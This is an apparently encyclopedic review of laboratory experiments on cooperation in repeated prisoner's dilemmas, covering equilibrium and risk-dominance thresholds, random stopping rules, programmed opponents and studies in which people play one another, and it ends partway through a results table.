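# Laboratory evidence on the shadow of the future in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

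## What theory predicts and how a laboratory creates an uncertain future

The shadow of the future is the effect that the prospect of meeting again has on how people treat each other now. Game theorists study it mainly through the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose between cooperating and taking advantage of each other (defecting). Players who expect retaliation later may do better to cooperate now, even if they care only about money. Economists and psychologists have tested this idea in laboratories since 1978, when Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play a repeated game with no known last round. Experiments since then have mostly found more cooperation when another round is more likely, but also a good deal of defection in games where cooperation could have been profitable.

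### The game and its last round

In a single round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives a reward, R. If both defect, each receives a smaller amount, P. If only one defects, the defector receives the highest payoff, T, and the cooperator receives the lowest, S. Because T exceeds R and P exceeds S, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less when both defect than when both cooperate.

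According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first experiment in early 1950. They had two colleagues play one hundred rounds, and the colleagues did not defect in every round, as theory says they should have. A match is a whole repeated game against one opponent (many papers call it a "supergame"), and when both players know which round is the last, theory predicts that they will defect throughout. Nothing follows round one hundred, so each player does best to defect in it. Both can foresee this in round ninety-nine, where cooperating therefore can't earn them anything later, so they defect there too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

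Besides a fixed length, the argument requires each player to be confident that the other will reason in this way. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, point out that if an opponent is certain to cooperate until betrayed, a selfish player in a match of known length should defect only in the last round.

When the ending is uncertain, there is no known last round from which the unraveling can start. Suppose the match continues after each round with a known probability δ, called the continuation probability. Its expected length is 1/(1−δ) rounds, which is two at δ = 1/2, four at δ = 3/4 and ten at δ = 9/10. Whenever a new round begins, the expected number of rounds remaining, including that one, is still 1/(1−δ). In comments on Flood and Dresher's draft, John Nash distinguished games with a fixed end from games without one, and observed that a constant chance of ending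 is equivalent to discounting future payoffs at an interest rate.

### When cooperation can be an equilibrium

Experimenters have used many different payoff tables. To compare them, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, subtract P from every payoff and divide by R − P. Mutual defection is then worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −ℓ. The temptation, g, is the extra gain from defecting on someone who cooperates, and the loss, ℓ, is the reduction in payoff from cooperating with someone who defects. The rescaling discards the absolute size of the payoffs, but the survey's pooled data showed no significant effect of the discarded factors on cooperation.

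A strategy in this game specifies a player's choice in the first round and after every possible history of play. Three strategies come up often. Always Defect defects in every round. Grim cooperates until either player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous choice.

Grim sets the yardstick for what is possible, since no punishment is harsher than permanent defection. Against a Grim opponent, a player who keeps cooperating earns 1 in each round, and the expected total is

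1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ).

A player who defects at once earns 1 + g in that round and nothing afterwards, because both players then defect until the match ends. Cooperating is at least as good if 1/(1−δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1+g).

This is the equilibrium threshold. Delaying the defection does not change the calculation because the chance of another round is always the same. If cooperating is worthwhile in round one, it is also worthwhile in round five. The threshold marks where mutual cooperation can be a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, whatever has happened in earlier rounds. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Grim's threat is credible because, once both players are defecting for good, neither can do better by stopping. Tit for Tat can also sustain cooperation, but it is not subgame-perfect.

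Above the threshold, the theory establishes only that cooperation is possible. Always Defect remains a best reply to itself at every value of δ, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the players are patient enough, there are also many equilibria between full cooperation and constant defection. The folk theorem shows that such players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that leave each at least as well off as that player could guarantee alone.

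The claim that a longer future raises cooperation needs an assumption from outside the theory. If players can coordinate on a public random signal, the set of payoffs they can sustain in equilibrium never shrinks as δ rises. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) adds the assumption that at least some players will take up any new opportunities, in which case cooperation should go up. This is a plausible conjecture about how people behave, but it leaves open how many of them will respond.

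### The risk of cooperating with a stranger

The equilibrium threshold does not depend on ℓ, because the calculation assumes a player who knows that the opponent is playing Grim. Someone who meets a stranger in a laboratory doesn't know this, and may well worry about what happens if the stranger defects. Economists call this strategic uncertainty, and they measure it with a simplified model in which the opponent plays Grim with probability p and Always Defect otherwise.

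A player who chooses Grim earns 1/(1−δ) if the opponent also plays Grim, and loses ℓ in the first round, then earns nothing, if the opponent always defects. On average Grim earns

p/(1−δ) − (1−p)ℓ.

Always Defect earns 1 + g once against Grim and nothing against itself, so its average is p(1+g). Setting p = 1/2 and asking when Grim does at least as well gives the risk-dominance threshold:

δ ≥ (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ).

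John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten devised risk dominance to choose between equilibria in simpler games, and Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo extended it to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The risk-dominance threshold is always higher than the equilibrium threshold because ℓ is positive. Lowering only S, the payoff for cooperating when the other player defects, raises the risk-dominance threshold but doesn't change the equilibrium threshold.

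Fixing p at one half is arbitrary. Solving instead for the p at which the two strategies earn the same gives

p = (1−δ)ℓ / (1 − (1−δ)(1+g−ℓ)).

The basin of attraction of Always Defect is the probability of facing Grim below which defecting pays better. A larger basin makes cooperation riskier. The basin is 1 at the equilibrium threshold, where cooperating is justified only if a player is certain that the opponent will play Grim. It falls to one half at the risk-dominance threshold and approaches zero as δ approaches 1. Below the equilibrium threshold, researchers set it to 1 because no belief about the opponent makes Grim the better choice.

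In one game from Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), T was 50 points, R was 40, P was 25 and S was 12. These payoffs give g = 10/15, or about 0.67, and ℓ = 13/15, or about 0.87. The equilibrium threshold is therefore 0.40, well below the risk-dominance threshold of about 0.61.

| Own strategy | Continuation probability | Opponent plays Grim | Opponent plays Always Defect |
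|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/2 | 80 | 37 |
| Always Defect | 1/2 | 75 | 50 |
| Grim | 3/4 | 160 | 87 |
| Always Defect | 3/4 | 125 | 100 |

At δ = 1/2 cooperation is an equilibrium, but a risky one. Choosing Grim over Always Defect gains 5 points if the opponent is cooperative and loses 13 if not, so it is the better choice only for a player who puts the chance of a cooperative opponent above 13/18, or about 0.72. At δ = 3/4 the possible gain rises to 35 points while the possible loss stays at 13, so the threshold falls to 13/48, or about 0.27. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, matters just as much. With R at 48 the two thresholds drop to 0.08 and 0.39; with R at 32 they rise to 0.72 and 0.82.

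Considering only two of the possible plans is a large simplification, but it matters less than it might seem. Replacing Grim with Tit for Tat would leave both measures unchanged, because Tit for Tat earns the same as Grim against both Grim and Always Defect. Whether people actually weigh the risk this way has to be tested with data.

### Ending a match by chance

Roth and Murnighan introduced the random stopping rule. After each round, a random draw with odds known to everyone decides whether the match continues, and the experimenter pays players for every round they play. Dal Bó had a participant roll a four-sided die in front of the room, but in most later experiments a computer makes the draw. If the probability of continuing is δ, players reach round two with probability δ and round three with probability δ², so their expected total payoff equals the value a player with discount factor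 δ would place on an endless game. The two games are therefore equivalent for risk-neutral players, who care only about the expected total.

Selten, Michael Mitzkewitz and Gerald Uhlich rejected the method in a 1997 article on duopoly, reprinted in Mitzkewitz (2018), *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination*. They argued that no session can run past the time available, so the probability of stopping cannot stay fixed and "must become one eventually." If participants know this, there is a last possible round, and backward induction can begin from it. They used a game of exactly twenty periods in their own experiment.

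Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey gives one reply, which is that the unraveling requires participants to believe that no further round is possible after some moment. People who reached that moment and were still playing would have little reason to keep believing this.

Dal Bó also asked participants to estimate the length of a match. At δ = 1/2, where the correct answer was 2 rounds, the average estimate was 1.96 and about 71 percent of participants were exactly right. At δ = 3/4, where it was 4 rounds, the average was 3.81 and about 56 percent were exactly right. Nearly 93 percent of participants gave an estimate at or below the correct number, so they did not cooperate more in random matches than in matches of fixed length simply because they imagined the random ones to be longer. In 1983, Murnighan and Roth had asked a harder question, the chance of at least two more rounds. People tended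 to overestimate it, but their answers rose strongly with δ.

These answers do not resolve Selten's objection, which concerns rare, very long matches. At δ = 3/4, only about one match in 300 reaches a twenty-first round, so a participant could believe that every match must end by some later round and still estimate the average length correctly. Duffy and colleagues report related behavior. Some of their participants stopped cooperating in a round they apparently guessed would be the last, as though the end became more likely the longer a match went on.

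The more robust defense is that most experiments compare treatments. Dal Bó argues that even if participants doubt the experimenter will let a long game continue, a higher δ will still raise their estimate of the chance of another round, provided those doubts do not themselves change much with δ. A comparison between δ = 1/2 and δ = 3/4 therefore requires only that participants believe another round is more likely under 3/4. Tests of exact thresholds are more vulnerable to these doubts. If participants act on a perceived probability somewhat below the announced one, a treatment with an announced δ just above the 0.40 threshold may have a perceived δ below it.

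### Payment, rematching and other designs

The stopping rule's other assumption is that players are risk neutral, and whether it is needed depends on how they are paid. *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo, 2012) compared paying for every round, for the last round only, and for one round drawn at random. Paying for the last round reproduces the endless game whatever a player's attitude to risk, because each round's chance of being the last is δ times that of the round before. Paying for a random round gives early rounds too much weight, because every match has a first round but few last long enough to have a tenth. At δ = 3/4, the first round would carry about 46 percent of the weight, against 25 percent in the endless game.

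The results of their prisoner's dilemma experiments matched these predictions, and behavior was similar whether they paid for all rounds or only the last. But Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2023), in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games*, argue that paying for all rounds typically gives players different preferences from those in the target game. The practical effect looks small for the prisoner's dilemma. In the game that Duffy and colleagues used, the equilibrium threshold is 0.5, and only risk aversion well above what economists usually measure would overturn the case for cooperation at δ = 0.67.

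When people play many matches in a session, the shadow of the future can extend beyond each match. If partners can meet again, or if people treated badly in one match retaliate against someone else in the next, the announced δ understates the shadow. Dal Bó ruled this out with a rotation in which no one met the same partner twice and no one's choices could affect the people they would meet later. Most experimenters rematch people at random, which allows more matches per session. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no difference in first-round cooperation between random rematching and the stricter schemes.

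The stopping rule also ties two things together that theory keeps apart, the number of rounds people play and the weight they should put on the future. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, separated them by comparing four designs, all with δ = 3/4:

- the standard rule;
- four certain rounds with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each time, followed by random stopping;
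- the same four shrinking rounds, followed by a single coordination game that stands in for the rest of the match;
- blocks of four rounds, in which players learn only at the end of a block whether the match had already stopped.

Cooperation fell under every design when the experimenters cut the reward so far that mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. But in the design that ended with a coordination game, experienced players ignored the match's history once they reached that game, and their earlier choices resembled those in a game of fixed length. Only the designs with a random ending produced behavior consistent with rewarding and punishing past conduct. *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory?* (2021), an experiment on a monetary economy, found similar behavior across three ways of inducing an endless game.

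The standard rule yielded the most cooperation of the four. Adding rounds with shrinking payoffs before the random ending raised the expected length from four rounds to seven without changing the discount factor. Fréchette and Yuksel estimate that this change led more players to always defect and fewer to rely on Grim, although a longer game might have been expected to increase cooperation.

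## Experiments with a programmed opponent

Whether cooperation is the better choice in a repeated game depends on what the opponent will do, and human opponents differ. An experimenter can remove that variation by fixing the opponent's strategy in advance. In the first experiments on the shadow of the future, researchers did this without telling participants the strategy. In more recent work, researchers disclosed it, which turns the game into a problem with one correct answer.

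### The experiments of 1978 and 1983

In Roth and Murnighan's 1978 experiment, 121 people each played three matches, with continuation probabilities of 0.105, 0.5 and 0.895. The expected lengths were about 1.1, 2 and 9.5 rounds. An experimenter played the opponent's part, always following Tit for Tat. Participants knew they faced a programmed opponent but not what its program was. Roth and Murnighan used a programmed opponent to "control for differences in subjects' behavior due to differences in their opponents," as quoted by Duffy and colleagues.

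According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, the temptation and the loss were both 0.5 in rescaled payoffs. The equilibrium threshold was therefore 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, and the risk-dominance threshold was 1/2. Cooperation was not an equilibrium at δ = 0.105. It was an equilibrium at δ = 0.5, which equals the risk-dominance threshold, and at δ = 0.895, which is far above both thresholds. In the first round, 23 participants (19 percent) cooperated at the lowest δ, 36 (29.75 percent) at the middle one and 44 (36.36 percent) at the highest.

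Cooperation rose with δ, as the theory suggests, but not by much. At δ = 0.895, Grim does better than Always Defect as long as the chance of facing Grim is above about 6 percent, yet nearly two-thirds of participants opened by defecting. The choice would have been even easier if they had known their opponent was playing Tit for Tat. Defecting once against Tit for Tat and then returning to cooperation gains 0.5 now and loses 1.5 in the next round, if there is one, so it is worthwhile only when δ is below 1/3.

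Murnighan and Roth (1983), in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, used twelve payoff tables and two opponent strategies, Tit for Tat and Grim. They told their 252 participants to expect a different person as their opponent in each of three sessions, but the experimenter played every match. This time, first-round cooperation did not rise steadily with δ.

| Continuation probability | 1978 experiment | 1983 experiment |
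|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 19% | 17.83% |
| 0.5 | 29.75% | 37.48% |
| 0.895 | 36.36% | 29.07% |

The 1983 figures are averages over all twelve payoff tables, and theory does not predict the same effect of δ in each. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.895 makes cooperation an equilibrium only in tables where the threshold lies between those values. Murnighan and Roth found that the effect of δ depended on the payoffs, and the model that best predicted the pattern was based on whether cooperation was an equilibrium. Dal Bó notes that in both studies people cooperated more, on average, when cooperation was an equilibrium. In the 1978 data, the cooperation rate was about 33 percent when it was an equilibrium and 19 percent when it was not.

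Averaging can weaken an effect but does not easily reverse it. If each table appeared equally often at each δ, some tables must have produced less cooperation at 0.895 than at 0.5, which the theory does not explain. In 1995, Roth wrote of the 1978 experiment that "the results remain equivocal." Most people had not cooperated even when the expected future was long, and cooperation in the follow-up had not risen steadily with δ.

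Both studies are harder to interpret because the experimenters gave cash prizes for the highest scores. According to a 2002 working paper by Dal Bó, the best player in the 1978 experiment won $10. In the 1983 experiment, the two highest average scores in each session won $40 and $20. The prizes were fixed, so one participant could gain only at another's expense. This problem is probably worse for the 1983 study, because its participants thought they were playing one another and cooperating would help someone who may be competing for the same prize. In the 1978 study, cooperation could not help a rival, but a prize for first place still rewards taking risks over earning a steady, good score.

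Participants also had only one match at each δ to learn how the game's payoffs worked. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from later experiments that the 1978 study would have found a much larger effect with experienced players. The experimenters did not disclose the opponent's strategy, so participants still had to guess how the opponent would respond to defection. A person who defected at δ = 0.895 may have cared little about the future or expected the opponent to defect anyway.

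### An opponent whose strategy is known

Participants in Duffy and colleagues' experiment passed a quiz on the rules, then played 24 matches against a computer that they knew was following Grim. The screen showed the continuation probability and, in each round, the choice the computer was about to make. Participants earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 30 for mutual defection, 120 for defecting while the computer cooperated, and 15 for cooperating while it defected.

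These payoffs give g = 1, ℓ = 1/3 and an equilibrium threshold of 0.5. Against a known Grim opponent, the best policy is to cooperate in every round if δ is above that threshold and to defect in every round if it is below. Concern for the other player should hardly matter, since that player is a computer. The researchers preferred Grim to Tit for Tat because it makes mistakes easier to identify. Returning to cooperation after a defection is never sensible against Grim, though it can be against Tit for Tat.

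One hundred students at the University of California, Irvine took part over Zoom in late 2020, and 149 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, played the same game. Everyone played four matches at each of six values of δ. Four of the values were below the threshold (0.1, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.4) and two were above it (0.67 and 0.7). Because referees questioned whether the results were robust, the researchers ran further sessions in person in 2025 with 101 other students. They raised most of the continuation probabilities, to a maximum of 0.85, and kept δ the same for four matches in a row.

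First-round cooperation among the online students rose from 9.5 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76.25 percent at δ = 0.7. Among the Mechanical Turk workers it rose from 25.5 to 73.8 percent over the same range, and in the in-person sessions from 15.4 percent at δ = 0.1 to 77.7 percent at δ = 0.85. So people respond to δ when they don't need to guess what the opponent will do. But their response was gradual, whereas the best policy switches abruptly from defection to cooperation at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.4, where defecting earns more on average, over half of both online groups cooperated, as did nearly half of the students in person. Risk aversion can't explain this excess cooperation, because it would have led to too much defection.

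To see whether the known opponent made a difference, Duffy and colleagues used Dal Bó and Fréchette's statistical estimates to predict how often people playing one another would cooperate. As δ rises from 0.1 to 0.7, predicted cooperation increases by about 10 percentage points for beginners and 47 points for people who have played 25 matches. The online students' rise of 67 points is well above both, which the researchers read as a sign that they had reduced strategic uncertainty. The Mechanical Turk workers' rise of 48 points is close to the prediction for experienced players. The online participants also saw δ change from match to match, which draws attention to it, while the estimates come from people who had met only one value.

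Only 2 of the 100 online students, 1 of the 149 workers and 3 of the 101 in-person students followed the best policy throughout. This standard is strict, since a person who understood the game completely but slipped in 2 percent of choices would complete the online version's 48 choices without an error only about 38 percent of the time. But few participants met a more lenient standard either. About 10 percent of each online group made at least 42 of the 48 choices correctly, and 17 percent of the in-person group made at least 87 of 99.

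Some of these mistakes lost participants a lot of points. In the 2025 sessions, a person following the best policy would have earned 7,650 points. A person who ignored δ and cooperated in every round would have earned 7,425, and about 86 percent of participants earned less than that.

### Two common mistakes

One common mistake was to cooperate for a while and then defect, apparently in the hope that the match was about to end. About 78 percent of the online students, 69 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers and 75 percent of the in-person students did this at least once. A participant who defects against the computer gains 45 points at once and loses 45 points in every later round. In every round, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1−δ). At δ = 0.85 that is about 5.7 rounds, so the participant gives up about 255 points on average to gain 45.

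Defecting is a gamble that sometimes succeeds, which may be why people keep trying it. One student in the 2025 sessions defected in round six of a match that happened to end there, and gained 45 points. Two matches later, with δ still at 0.85, the same student defected in round six again, but that match ran for fifteen rounds and the student lost 360 points by defecting.

Late defection did not become less common with practice. Among the online students, it rose from 10 percent of matches in the first half of the session to 14 percent in the second. None of their matches lasted more than five rounds, and 17 percent of these students earned at least as much as the best policy would have, without always following it. In the longer matches of 2025, nobody earned more than the best policy would have.

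Late defection is hard to interpret when people play one another, because a player who stops cooperating may simply fear that the partner is about to defect. In these experiments the computer could not defect first, so that fear had no basis. At least some of the mid-match defection between people may therefore come from guesses about when the match will end rather than from distrust.

The other common mistake was to cooperate after defecting. By then the computer would defect for the rest of the match regardless, so each such choice earned 15 points instead of 30 and brought no later benefit. Just over half of each online group and about 60 percent of the students who took part in person did this at least once, even though the screen showed what the computer was going to do. A slip, or a wish to check that the display was right, might explain a single case, but is less convincing for the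 24 to 34 percent of participants in each group who did it in three or more matches. The mistake became rarer with practice but never disappeared.

Duffy and colleagues explain the errors with a model of inattention. Each person combines a rough calculation of what cooperation is worth at the current δ with a default belief from life outside the laboratory, and people whose calculations are noisier rely more on the default. Under this model, mistakes should be most common near the threshold, where cooperating and defecting are worth almost the same. In the online sessions, first-round mistakes were most common at δ values of 0.33 and 0.4, as the model predicts, but any model of noisy choice would predict something similar.

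Differences between participants give the model more specific support. The researchers gave participants a cognitive reflection test, a set of questions whose intuitive answers tend to be wrong. Online participants with higher scores responded more strongly to δ and were less likely to cooperate after defecting. Among lower scorers, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more, though this relationship was only marginally significant for the Mechanical Turk workers. Even higher scorers guessed about when the game would end, and their cooperation fell in later rounds, while that of lower scorers showed no consistent pattern.

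Duffy and colleagues doubt that people would make fewer errors against human opponents, who are harder to predict. If they are right, some of the defection in ordinary experiments comes from people who misjudge the game and would defect even if they trusted their partner.

### Facing a machine

How far these results carry over to human partners also depends on whether people treat machines differently. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) tested this online with 1,847 people, who each played ten matches. Some played other participants, some played an algorithm that imitated those participants' recorded choices, and some played an algorithm that had learned to maximize its own earnings against the imitator. The researchers told people which type of opponent they had, but not its strategy. The equilibrium threshold was 0.375 and the risk-dominance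 threshold was about 0.58. The table gives participants' first-round cooperation after their first three matches.

| Opponent | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Algorithm imitating people | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| Algorithm maximizing its earnings | 10% | 8% | 57% |

People cooperated most at the highest δ, whichever opponent they faced. But they cooperated 11 to 23 percentage points less with the imitating algorithm than with other people, although the algorithm was designed to behave as people did. Knowing that the opponent was a machine was apparently enough to lower cooperation, so the level of cooperation with a programmed opponent is a poor guide to how much people cooperate with each other.

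Cooperation rose most steeply with δ against the earnings-maximizing algorithm, but the algorithm's own behavior also changed with δ. It never cooperated in the first round at δ = 0.4 or 0.55, and always did at 0.85. Against each type of opponent, more than half of participants cooperated in the first round of their first match. Much of the later difference could therefore reflect what people had learned about the algorithm rather than their response to δ. Blonski and colleagues emphasize that the algorithm began to cooperate just where the risk-dominance threshold predicts, but the experiment tested only three values of δ, so any switching point between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit equally well.

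The computer played Grim at every δ, so Duffy and colleagues could isolate how a person weighs a gain now against losses later. Their design leaves out the problem of coordinating with someone who is equally unsure. If two strangers played the same game at δ = 0.67, a player would expect to do better with Grim than with Always Defect only if they put the chance that the other was playing Grim above about 24 percent. Each would estimate this chance and revise it after every match based on how earlier partners had played. A computer with a fixed strategy cannot reproduce this process, because nothing a participant does in one match affects how the computer plays the next.

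## Experiments in which people play one another

Early experiments in which people played one another found that a longer future raised cooperation only modestly. Dal Bó describes a 1994 experiment by Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal in which contributions to a public good rose from 29 percent when people met once to 40 percent when they met repeatedly. Participants did not know what contributing cost the others, which may have made cooperation harder. Dal Bó tested the theory in a plain prisoner's dilemma and paid people in proportion to the points they earned.

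### Separating an open future from a longer match

Raising δ makes it more likely that another round will follow, but it also makes matches longer on average. People might cooperate more in a longer match simply because good relations could benefit them over more rounds. Earlier experiments had found more cooperation in matches of known length than in single rounds, although theory predicts none in either. A rise in cooperation with δ would therefore not be enough to show that the prospect of retaliation caused it.

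Dal Bó used control sessions to separate the effect of the shadow of the future from that of match length. The participants were 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a die roll determined whether a match continued after each round. The probability of continuing, δ, was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the expected lengths were 1, 2 and 4 rounds. In the other half, the controls, matches lasted exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds, and participants knew the length in advance. Because expected lengths were the same in both kinds of session, first-round cooperation would also be the same if length were all that mattered.

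Each participant played five to ten paid matches at each length. Dal Bó left the first three out of the main analysis because people were still learning. In the remaining matches with a random ending, people cooperated in about 9 percent of choices at δ = 0, 27 percent at δ = 1/2 and 38 percent at δ = 3/4. The table shows how cooperation changed within a match.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
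|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, δ = 0 | 9.2% | – | – | – |
| Fixed, 1 round | 10.3% | – | – | – |
| Random, δ = 1/2 | 30.9% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| Fixed, 2 rounds | 13.3% | 6.9% | – | – |
| Random, δ = 3/4 | 46.2% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |
| Fixed, 4 rounds | 34.6% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |

In matches with an expected length of four rounds, first-round cooperation was 46.2 percent when the ending was random and 34.6 percent when it was fixed. By round four the gap had widened, with rates of 34.6 percent and 10.6 percent. People who knew that round four was the last cooperated about as rarely as people who played each other only once. A die roll ended the random-ending matches regardless of how people had played, so matches between partners who got along were no more likely to reach round four.

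Length alone also raised first-round cooperation. Going from one fixed round to four raised it by 24 percentage points, about two-thirds of the 37-point rise between δ = 0 and δ = 3/4. For the shorter matches, length alone raised it by only 3 points, compared with 22. Experience weakened the effect of length. Cooperation in fixed four-round matches fell from 32 percent in the first match to 25 percent in the fifth, the last that every control session reached. At δ = 3/4, cooperation varied a lot from match to match but showed no such decline.

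Another way to remove the shadow of the future is to change people's partners after every round. Dal Bó reports that John Duffy and Jack Ochs did this in an experiment with δ = 0.9. People cooperated 55 percent of the time when they kept the same partner throughout a match and 6 percent when their partner changed every round.

### Why some studies found no gap

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found no significant difference in cooperation between fixed and random endings. Eighty students each played a single match of at least 22 rounds. Some knew that the match would end after round 22, and others knew only that it would last at least that long. For the rest, a random draw decided whether play continued after round 22, with a probability of either 1/6 or 5/6. Over the first 22 rounds, people cooperated 41.8 percent of the time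 with a known ending, 51.1 percent with an unknown one, and 60.0 and 61.3 percent with the two random ones.

The gap between known and random endings was therefore larger than Dal Bó's first-round gap. It was not statistically significant because each condition had only ten pairs, whose cooperation ranged from almost none to every round. The similarity between the two random endings is harder to explain, because cooperation was an equilibrium at a continuation probability of 5/6 but not at 1/6 (the threshold was about 0.31). However, the two conditions differed only after round 22, and that difference would affect earlier choices only if people reasoned backward from that point.

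People playing their first match may not reason this way. In the published version of the study, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2012), Normann and Wallace suggest that people need practice, such as playing several matches, before backward induction has much effect on how they play. Dal Bó and Fréchette give the same explanation in their survey. It fits the finding that even these beginners cooperated significantly less in the last three rounds if they knew when the match would end.

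Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017) found no consistent difference in overall cooperation between matches of exactly five rounds and matches of random length (δ = 0.8) in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*. Participants chose how much to contribute to a fund that benefited their whole group of two or four. They played 15 matches, so inexperience does not explain the results. As they gained experience, though, contributions in the final round fell much further when the ending was fixed.

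One possible reason is that public goods games are more complicated. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, point out that people in these games play with a group and choose from a range of contributions. In their experiment, 180 students played one match each in groups of four. Contributions began at about half of what people could give, whether the ending was fixed or random. They were significantly higher overall with a random ending, mainly because contributions collapsed toward the end of the fixed matches. A known ending can evidently affect people in their first match, but at that stage it mostly affects the late rounds.

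Payoffs also affect cooperation. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) chose payoffs that would produce high initial cooperation whether the ending was fixed or random. They compared matches of exactly eight rounds with matches in which δ was 7/8, and about 80 percent of people cooperated in the first round of both. By round eight, cooperation had fallen below 20 percent in the fixed matches but remained high in the random ones. People also predicted their partner's next choice. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, they put the chance that their partner would cooperate again below 60 percent when round eight was the last, and above 95 percent when the match might continue. People understood how the two games differed, so equal cooperation in the first round does not show that they ignored the ending.

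The usual advantage of a random ending over a known one can reverse when people can react almost instantly. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, let players switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second. In matches lasting 20 seconds on average, people cooperated 63.3 percent of the time when the ending was known and 52.3 percent when it was random. In 60-second matches, the difference was not significant. When players can react this quickly, a defector gains little before the partner responds, and there is no distinct last round from which cooperation could unravel.

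This explains why a known ending did not reduce cooperation, but not why a random ending did. Bigoni and colleagues attribute the reversal to learning. A random ending produces some very short matches, in which defecting pays well, so people take longer to discover that cooperation usually earns more. In another treatment, they announced each match's length in advance but used the lengths from the randomly ended matches. The results suggested that unpredictability slowed the growth of cooperation more than variation in length did.

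### Changing the equilibrium but not the risk threshold

Dal Bó also tested whether people respond to the equilibrium threshold itself. Mutual cooperation paid each player 65 points in half of the sessions and 75 in the other half. In all sessions, defecting on a cooperator earned 100 points and cooperating with a defector earned 10.

| | 65-point game | 75-point game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for mutual defection | 35 | 45 |
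| Temptation, g | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| Loss, ℓ | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Equilibrium threshold | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Risk-dominance threshold | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mutual cooperation at δ = 0 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Mutual cooperation at δ = 1/2 | 3.2% | 18.8% |
| Mutual cooperation at δ = 3/4 | 20.7% | 25.6% |

At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the 75-point game but not in the 65-point game. The difference in incentives is small. Against a Grim opponent, always cooperating earns an average of 5 points (2.5 cents) more than always defecting in the 75-point game and 5 points less in the 65-point game. Yet both players cooperated in 18.8 percent of rounds in the 75-point game and in only 3.2 percent in the 65-point game.

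The temptation and the loss add up to 2 in both games, so both have a risk-dominance threshold of 2/3. The 18.8 percent was therefore observed below that threshold. In the 75-point game, a player who chose Grim over Always Defect would gain 5 points against a Grim opponent and lose 35 against one who always defected. Grim was the better choice only for someone at least 87.5 percent sure of meeting Grim. Players also lost more by cooperating with a defector in this game than in the 65-point game, which should have discouraged cooperation.

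Different people played the two games, but those in the 75-point sessions were no more cooperative at δ = 0. The gap was also much smaller at δ = 3/4, where cooperation is an equilibrium in both games. This suggests that people cooperated more in the 75-point game at δ = 1/2 because cooperation was an equilibrium there, although two games are not enough to tell whether cooperation jumps at the threshold or rises gradually as the temptation falls. There was less support for the prediction that rounds with only one cooperator would be more common in the 65-point game at δ = 1/2, where they can be part of an equilibrium. They were not significantly more common than in the 75-point game.

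Even where cooperation was an equilibrium, most people did not achieve it. Both players defected in 56 percent of rounds in the 75-point game at δ = 1/2. At δ = 3/4, which is above both thresholds in both games, both players still defected in nearly half of all rounds. Dal Bó concluded that a cooperative equilibrium did not appear to be enough for people to learn to cooperate.

### Six games with time to learn

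Ten matches may be too few for people to settle into an equilibrium. In their 2011 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students at New York University play between 23 and 77 matches each. They combined two continuation probabilities with three rewards for mutual cooperation, and kept the other payoffs at 50, 25 and 12 points. Each of the six treatments had three sessions of 12 to 20 people, and the continuation probability and payoffs stayed the same throughout each session. The table gives first-round cooperation and the basin of attraction of Always Defect, which is larger when cooperation is riskier.

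| δ | Reward, R | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Basin of Always Defect | Cooperation, first match | Cooperation, all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1 | 34.1% | 9.8% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 54.0% | 18.7% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 56.5% | 39.0% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 34.1% | 25.6% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 36.8% | 61.1% |
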